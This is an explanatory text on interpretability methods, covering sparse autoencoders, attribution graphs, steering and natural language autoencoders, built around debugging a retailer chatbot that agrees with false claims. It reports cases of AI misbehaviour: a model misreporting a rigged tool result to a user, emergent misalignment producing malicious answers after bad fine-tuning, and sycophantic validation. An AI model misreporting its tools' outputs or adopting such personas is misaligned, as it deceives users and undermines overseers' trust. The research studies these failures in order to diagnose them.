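In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. He wrote that the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were hard to read because of problems in its architecture and weak tools. With an improved architecture and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.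 He also re-examined the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. He now thinks no later neuron reads that combination.

For language models, Cammarata draws on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining mixing of jobs to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron expands from one use to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that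 the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Other experiments support parts of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was again with random text. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

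Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that part of the disagreement is over whether to define a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds to the output. The "John" neuron activates on both hacking tools and scripture, but it adds only one thing to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The replies to Goodfire concern scale and the choice of text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.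 No one has yet run the same check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

In the other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the explanations would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. This question matters more for debugging than the exact percentage, because bugs in deployed models often appear on inputs that ordinary test text doesn't contain.

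Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation with 286,000 parts would be hard to use. An SAE describes one layer's activation with perhaps 64 or 160 latents, but the description is approximate and depends on how the SAE was trained. A model's neurons stay the same from one investigation to the next. A sensible investigator would probably look at both, and trust a finding more when it shows up in both.

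A further alternative is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also largely from Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece detects one direction, $V_c$, in its input and writes another, $U_c$, to its output. The pieces are trained so that only a few are needed on any input and the others can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. An engineer can edit the pieces directly because they are parts of the model's weights, whereas an SAE's latents describe what a layer has computed. Bushnaq and colleagues edited pieces by hand to change how a model predicts emotions. They also found less feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower units. Their model had four layers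 and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so for now most people debugging a product can't use the method.

### Known answers and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

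When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The features in this test were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic, but the failure on rare features is a bad sign for debugging, because a bug such as a false claim about a shop's returns policy is rare in an SAE's training text.

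For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores could tell a trained SAE from one with random parts. They froze the encoder at random values, froze the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They called the last version "soft-frozen". These are some of their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

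| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, 160 active) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels (BatchTopK, 160 active) | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given here |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK, 160 or more active) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing some latents makes a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment. With 225 active latents, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

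The soft-frozen version does best, but it is less random than its name suggests, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to learn a good deal in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen decoder is a fairer random baseline, and it does clearly worse than a trained SAE on two of the scores. However, partly or wholly random dictionaries do nearly as well as trained SAEs on the labels and the single-latent test, which are the scores an investigator with one interesting latent is most likely to quote. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict against SAEs.

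The difficulty extends beyond SAEs. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

### Whether the same latents come back

If a latent reflects something in the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find it again, but often it doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of latents recurred. In GPT-2, recurrence was worse among the latents that seemed to matter most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of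 the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

Delisle and Tan traced this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions, mostly at a few token positions. In several models, these values put more than 90% of the variation in activations along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction, but TopK training does not determine which combination of latents it uses. If the direction is $(1, 0)$, an activation of $(6, 0)$ can come from one latent pointing along it or from two latents, $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 5 \times (0.6, -0.8)$, whose vertical parts cancel. Each training run finds a different set of latents. Removing one of the two leaves a vertical error of 4 that was never in the activation, so the latent looks important even though it is only half of an arbitrary pair.

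The same direction inflates the reconstruction score. If it accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{share of the rest left unexplained}}{\text{share of the total left unexplained}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of everything outside that direction unexplained.

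To repair this fault, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on activation size to the TopK objective had a similar effect because, as in the worked example, the penalty breaks the tie. Two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weaker, had little trouble to begin with. Even after the repair, though, only 44–68% of all latents in a dictionary recurred.

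More training data makes latents more likely to recur across runs, but the usual scores are a poor guide to whether there is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the larger run rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet with only 5 million tokens, reconstruction and several other scores were already close to the larger run's.

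Defenders of SAEs have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that although individual latents often fail to recur, groups of them span much the same space in each run, and the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The instability would then be mostly in how each SAE divides up a region of activation space. This makes claims about the whole region more trustworthy, but it helps much less when a bug report relies on a single latent.

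### Latents that drop out

A latent can also fail to activate when the property it tracks is present. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a passage stayed active after the passage was reworded without changing its meaning. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, common latents nearly always stayed active. For rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128.

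A larger $k$ gives latents more places but makes them more likely to drop out, because the cutoff then falls among many latents with almost equal scores, and a small change in wording reorders them. The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6%. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so a developer who chose $k$ for the best reconstruction would have made the rare latents less reliable. An extra training term that keeps active latents ranked above their rivals in the reworded text raised the rate at which latents stayed active by 8.83 percentage points. Some dropouts are legitimate, because a latent may track a particular word that the rewording removed.

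An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that the retailer's model failed to register a false claim. The engineers could conclude that the model agreed blindly, when it had registered the false claim and agreed anyway, only because the relevant latent ranked 129th.

### Whether the dictionary helps with a task

Lucius Bushnaq complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed, but replied that reconstruction is not the only thing that matters and proposed also measuring how well people can explain when a latent is active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

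In 2025 Nanda's own team published negative results on using SAEs for practical tasks. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than an ordinary probe on the raw activations. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar weakness in neurons, which detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

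These comparisons favor the probe because someone has already decided what to look for and collected examples of it. People debugging a model often start without a target or examples. An SAE can point to something unexpected that replies agreeing with customers may have in common, and the investigator can then gather examples and train a probe for it. The negative results are a good reason not to use an SAE as the final detector, but they count less against using one to get ideas about what to look for.

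### Checks before a latent counts as evidence

The retailer's engineers could test their latent for false policy claims in about a week, starting with how they found it. If they searched 73,728 latents for one that separates false claims from true ones, about 74 would pass a statistical test with a 0.1% false-positive rate by chance. They should choose the latent on half of their conversations and report its accuracy on the other half. They can also run the same search on an SAE with a frozen random decoder to see how good a latent it finds among untrained directions. If they score the label automatically, they should repeat the scoring with different random seeds. The same SAE on the same data should get the same score each time, a requirement that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets for SAE benchmarks.

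The engineers should test the label against harder contrasts than random text. They would write pairs of messages that differ only in whether the claim is true, such as "I have 30 days to return these" and "I have 60 days to return these". They would add questions that mention 60 days without claiming anything, and false claims about warranties and delivery. They should also read passages where the latent is weakly active, not just the strongest ones. If it is active for every mention of "60", it responds to the number rather than to whether the claim is false.

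Next, the engineers would reword each false claim several ways and record the latent's score before the cutoff is applied, to see whether the score fell just short when the latent didn't activate. They would also train a second SAE from a different random start and look for a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. Delisle and Tan require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If there is no match, the engineers can check whether massive activations are the cause, and whether a group of latents in the second SAE represents the same feature. If such a group exists, they should make their claim about the group.

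They should also train an ordinary probe on the same labelled messages. If the probe separates true claims from false ones much better than the latent does, the model encodes more about the distinction than the dictionary captured. Finally, they can replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and rerun the 400 false claims. If the model then agrees with far fewer of them, part of the bug's cause lies in what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and no latent in the dictionary will explain that part.

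A latent that passes all of these checks reliably tracks false policy claims, but they don't show whether the model's reply depends on it. Testing that requires an intervention on the running model.

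## Showing that a feature caused an output

A latent can be active while a model produces a bad output, and it can predict which inputs lead to that output. Ablating the latent can prevent the output, and adding it can produce the output. A latent can have one of these four properties without the others, even though any one of them can look like proof that the latent caused the output.

The invented figures below describe four latents in the retailer's updated model, which agrees with 62% of 400 false claims about policy. The engineers "add" a latent by steering every conversation along its decoder direction.

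| What the latent tracks | Active when the model agrees | Active when it corrects the customer | Agreement after ablation | Agreement after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop policy | 100% | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Customer has a receipt | 80% | 25% | 62% | 62% |
| Customer makes a claim | 100% | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Cheerleading | 0% | 0% | 62% | 97% |

The policy latent is active in every bad reply, but only because every message is about policy. The receipt latent predicts agreement because customers with receipts tend to make more plausible claims, but the model's reply does not depend on the latent. Ablating the claim latent prevents most of the agreement because the model then has no claim to agree with and gives the real policy. Adding the cheerleading latent makes the model agree with nearly everything, but that latent was inactive in all 400 conversations, so it cannot have caused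 any of the bad replies.

Even the claim latent is a cause only as a background condition, like oxygen in a house fire. The engineers need a latent that was more active when the model agreed than when it corrected the customer, and agreement must fall when they return that latent to the lower level. Each test takes another run of the model, and a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of latents or more, so investigators usually estimate all the effects with a method that takes little compute and then test a shortlist.

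### The attribution score

Let $F(h)$ be a score for the output, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", written as a function of the activation $h$ at one layer and token. Latent $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, so it adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. Ablating it subtracts that amount, and the true effect is

$$\Delta_i = F(h) - F(h - z_i d_i)$$

If $F$ is close to a straight line over this range, the change equals the slope times the distance. The slope of $F$ along $d_i$ is $\nabla_h F \cdot d_i$, and the distance is $z_i$. This gives the first-order attribution score:

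$$\Delta_i \approx A_i = z_i\,(\nabla_h F \cdot d_i)$$

One backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, gives $\nabla_h F$ for every latent. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching in the same way, but uses the difference between two prompts' activations instead of the change from ablation.

In an invented example, let the later layers compute

$$F(h) = 5\,\sigma(h_1) + 0.5\,h_2, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

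where $\sigma$ rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. Let the decoder directions be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let the activation be $(4, 2)$.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 |
| Slope of $F$ along the latent's direction | 0.088 | 0.5 |
| Attribution score | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Effect of full ablation | 2.41 | 1.00 |

Attribution ranks latent 2 well above latent 1, but ablating latent 1 has more than twice the effect of ablating latent 2. Latent 1 is on the flat part of $\sigma$, where a small change has almost no effect, but ablation moves it down the whole steep part. Integrated gradients, which takes more compute, averages the slope at several points between the ablated and the original activation. Four evenly spaced points are enough here to recover 2.41.

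The formula also separates what a latent did from what it could do. A third latent with a slope of 3 and an activation of zero would get an attribution score of zero, although adding it would raise $F$ faster than adding either of the others. For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, recommend attribution over the gradient alone. They also measure $z_i$ from its average over many prompts instead of from zero, so a direction that is equally present in all of them scores about zero.

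Errors like the one for latent 1 are common in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects were only weakly related to measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) traced many missed components to attention, which also has flat regions where a small change has no effect. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the later steps found many of these components.

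Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a warning sign from the curvature of $F$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the activation, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, and $\hat\Delta$ is the first-order estimate. Values near 1 or above mean the error may be about as large as the estimate. Latent 2 scores 0 and latent 1 scores about 1.9. Adding the curvature term to latent 1's estimate raises it only to 1.03, so for large changes Zhang and Wang split the correction into several steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error by up to 82%. The curvature has to be computed over the whole network after the component, because the component's own curvature was almost unrelated to it.

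Investigators often run exact tests only on the components with the highest attribution scores. This reveals overestimated effects but would miss latent 1. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore also measure a sample from the whole ranking. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the estimates for those components tended to be wrong in the same direction on other prompts. Corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in estimated average effects on a factual-recall task by 75% to 79%.

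Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, applied attribution to a bug much like the retailer's. Two models judged moral dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the other's from 76.2% to 72.6%, but a search of 500 replies from the second model found only four that mentioned it. The researchers trained a small network to edit activations to imitate adding or removing the suggestion. They scored each edit with integrated gradients, then ablated a selection of edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between score and measured effect was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for the size of the edit alone. The scores are therefore accurate enough to help choose which edits to test, but not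 to establish a cause without testing. Many of the top-scoring edits fell on line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question, so the researchers patched the original models at those positions and found that the positions carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution score links one latent to the output but doesn't show why the latent was active. An attribution graph traces the chain back to the input. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents in every layer and the candidate output tokens, and each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free library that builds these graphs from a single prompt, for open models with up to 14 billion weights.

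The library uses transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. It holds the attention weights and the model's internal rescaling factors at the values they had on the prompt. With those frozen, the input to any latent $t$ is a plain sum:

$$u_t = b_t + \sum_s w_{s \to t} + \sum_e w_{e \to t}$$

Here $b_t$ is a constant and $w_{s \to t}$ is the contribution of an earlier latent or input token $s$. The last sum covers the error nodes $e$, which hold the part of each feed-forward block's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edges are exact for the frozen model because every step between one latent and the next is now linear. The software then prunes the graph to the most influential nodes and edges, since the full graph is too dense to read.

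An error node has no label, and the graph does not trace what produced it. If named latents supply 3 units of an input of 5 and error nodes supply the other 2, the graph leaves 40% of that input unexplained. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph dominated by error nodes may miss important mechanisms. Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, an investigator sets a latent to a new value and reruns the model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

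### The misreported tool result

In early 2026, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the result was 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The system prompt said that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, but it also told the model to report results accurately.

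Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an early look at the SAE found active latents for bugs and for deception, so the investigators considered whether the model had intended to deceive the user. They then built an attribution graph for the reported answer, using a related kind of dictionary instead of transcoders.

The graph contained two competing paths. In the first, the model attended to the tool's output, where a latent for "ends in 92" was active, and this raised the score of the wrong answer. In the second, it attended to the user's question. The model had already computed the answer while processing the question, before it called the tool, and a latent for "ends in 91" was active there. The second path contributed more, so the model wrote 491.

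The timing of the deception latents is also evidence against a planned lie. They were active on tokens after the model had written 491. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so those activations cannot have influenced the choice of answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that a separate method, which describes activations in words, also found references to deception at the misreported answer and not before it. When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote a question asking whether the output was really 491. These results suggest that the model represented its report as false after writing it.

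This is good evidence against planned deception, but it has gaps. Dictionaries miss features, so the lack of an earlier deception latent would be weak evidence without the graph's alternative explanation. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it can't show why the model gave more weight to its own answer than to the tool's. The system prompt may have contributed, which editing the prompt could test. Neither account reports ablating the "ends in 91" latent to see whether the model would then report 492. The user received a false report whether or not the model planned to deceive, but the diagnosis changes the repair. The model needs to learn to report disagreements with its tools, and training against scheming would probably not fix the problem.

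Anthropic relied more on training records to explain a second odd answer from the same model. While solving a geometry problem during training, the model repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, and then wrote 48. Using a graph, Anthropic traced the 48 to a latent for saying "48" that was active while the model read the problem. The training records point to the same cause, because the data listed 48 as the answer and training had therefore rewarded the model for writing it.

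### Emergent misalignment and persona latents

A graph explains one output on one prompt, but some bugs change a model's behavior across many prompts. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. They asked the models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed malice or promoted crime. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while a model trained on subtly wrong health advice gave them about 60% of the time.

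To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the 44 questions through the models before and after the bad training and kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each latent as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Of the ten latents that stood out, the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others track sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona latent made 57% of the original model's answers misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models.

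The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text, including villains, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. This fits with the finding that OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main comparison. The rise was also visible when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the misalignment test detected nothing.

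The latent does not account for the whole change, however. Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of bad behaviour separately:

| Model | Misaligned overall | Illegal recommendations | Factually wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o steered with "toxic persona" | 57% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o steered with "sarcastic advice" | 43% | 76% | 0% |
| GPT-4o steered with "sarcasm/satire" | 38% | 43% | 22% |
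| Fine-tuned on subtly wrong health advice | 60% | 84% | 83% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% | 14% | 12% |

Steering with the toxic persona latent matches the health model's overall score but produces none of its factual errors, and no single latent reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. Steering against the latent suppresses misalignment, but this is weak evidence that the latent caused it, just as reducing sycophancy with a push towards scepticism was weak evidence of what caused the sycophancy. Latents that became less active also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes several that represent a helpful assistant and links them causally to good behaviour. The bad training seems to have weakened these helpful characters as well as strengthening others.

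The search also began with the latents whose activity had changed most, which may not be the ones that caused the behaviour, and it required a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing removed both limits by ranking latents with attribution. They sampled one misbehaving model repeatedly on the same prompts until they had pairs of good and bad completions. For each latent, they subtracted the good completion's attribution score from the bad one's, which largely cancels out whatever the two completions have in common, and then averaged the differences over the pairs.

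Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model trained on wrong health information, using 35 pairs, and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. The same latent came first both times. They call it "provocative", and it is most active on heated political argument. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

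The retailer's engineers could use this method directly, because their model agrees with some false claims and corrects others, and many prompts will probably yield both kinds of reply. They should be careful with the final check, though. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose attribution because it estimates which latents caused a completion, but they confirmed their choices by steering, which tests which latents can cause one. Steering with the provocative latent produced aggressive and often violent text, which a grader might mark as bad whether or not the latent caused the original complaints.

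### Whether successful steering identifies the cause

Steering with a latent can show that it is able to produce an output, but not that it caused the output in the original run, because a model can often reach the same output in more than one way. The latent's label doesn't establish the cause either, because the latent's effect can depend on the steering strength. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) steered a model with a latent for tennis after the words "My favorite sport is". At strength 1, the model's answer changed from baseball to soccer, and it discussed tennis only at strength 2.

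A steering vector can also be large enough to push a model's activations far outside their normal range. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the change that occurs naturally when a model performs a task. They gave a Llama model English words paired with Spanish translations, either matched correctly or shuffled so that they no longer taught the task. The steering vector was an average of what selected attention heads produced on correct prompts. Adding it at one layer on the shuffled prompts achieved 82% of the improvement that came from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. But the vector was 26 times as large as the natural difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer. When scaled down to the natural size, it achieved only about 2% of the improvement.

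In a Qwen model that put verbs into the past tense, the vector was 77 times the natural size, and its effect fell from 54% to under 1% when it was scaled down. Copying the correct prompt's real activation into that one layer did almost nothing in either model, so the vectors worked without recreating the models' normal state at that layer. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well, so the ratios may differ elsewhere. Still, the persona experiments could have the same problem despite their limit on incoherent answers, because a model can stay coherent under an unnaturally large push. It would be more informative to compare the size of the push with how much the latent's activity rose during the bad training.

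Random directions are the usual control, and most steering vectors pass it easily. When *Angular Steering* (2025) steered six models using random directions, five barely changed and the sixth changed erratically. A harder control uses directions that represent something else. Shih and colleagues tried vectors of the same length taken from other tasks and from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts. In Llama, these had little effect or worsened performance. In Qwen, three of them scored between 61% and 67%, compared with 54% for the task's own vector and 18% for a random direction. An investigator using only the random control would have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to its task.

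Backup mechanisms, like the redundancy that Pandey suspected in a large model, cause the opposite mistake, in which an investigator rules out a real cause because ablating it changes nothing. If the retailer's model agrees whenever either of two latents is active, and both are active, it will keep agreeing unless both are ablated. Shih and colleagues measured something similar in models they had trained to track a hidden state through a series of moves. Under one set of rules, blocking a single attention connection removed 94% of the traced effect. Under a slightly different set, blocking any single component removed at most 24%, and removing 69% required blocking four connections together. Investigators should therefore ablate groups of high-scoring latents as well as single ones.

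The same experiment offers a better test than steering alone. The models wrote down the state after each move, and Shih and colleagues changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the models were using that representation, the next state they wrote should follow from the edited value and the next move. It did 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the move, the answer changed to match, so the models were computing with the edited value rather than simply being pushed towards one answer.

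The retailer's engineers could do the same if they find where the model represents the return limit a customer has claimed. They would change that representation from 60 days to 45, leave the customer's message unchanged, and ask about headphones bought 40 and 50 days ago. A model that relies on the customer's claim should accept the first return and refuse the second. If the edit had only made the model more likely to refuse returns in general, it would tend to refuse both.

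## Describing activations in plain language

Engineers can change the return limit that the model represents only if they already suspect that it represents one and know where to look. Early in an investigation, they often have no such suspicion, and activation verbalization is a way to get one. A second language model, the verbalizer, takes an activation from the model under study and describes it in ordinary English.

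This differs from asking the model to explain itself. If the engineers ask the customer-service model why it accepted 60 days, it processes the whole conversation again and may draw conclusions that it never drew while replying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on the model reporting honestly. A verbalizer usually receives a single activation and no transcript, so it has less to draw new conclusions from, though it can still draw some.

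Verbalization also differs from labelling latents. A label such as "false claims about shop policy" describes one latent in a dictionary across all inputs, while a verbalizer writes a new description for each activation. That description can combine several ideas or name one that no dictionary contains. However, nobody can trace a sentence in the description back to a particular part of the activation, whereas a latent's value comes from a simple calculation that anyone can inspect.

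### Decoders that answer questions

Earlier verbalizers answered questions about activations. *LatentQA* named this task and introduced a way to make training data for it. Researchers give a model an instruction, such as to write about quantum mechanics, and record its activations during the conversation. They pair those activations with questions whose answers follow from the instruction, then fine-tune a decoder on the pairs. The decoder outperformed competing probes at tasks such as uncovering hidden system prompts. Training for activation oracles, a later version, adds yes-or-no questions and predicting the text before or after the activation, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026).

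This kind of training only covers questions that researchers can already answer, and the question can suggest a reply. An engineer who asks whether the model represents a claim as false has already given the decoder a topic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles' narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

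### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without being given a question about it. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the activation from the description alone. If the estimate is close, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activation.

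Training scales every activation $h$ to length 1 and minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here AV is the verbalizer, $z$ is a description it writes, and AR is the reconstructor. To judge how large this error is, researchers compare it with $V$, the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. Their score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

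$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \mathcal{L}/V$$

An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation instead of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This initial training usually gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

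The two networks then train together. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. The reconstructor's target is the original activation, which is known, so it learns by ordinary regression from the descriptions the verbalizer has just written. By the end of training, FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

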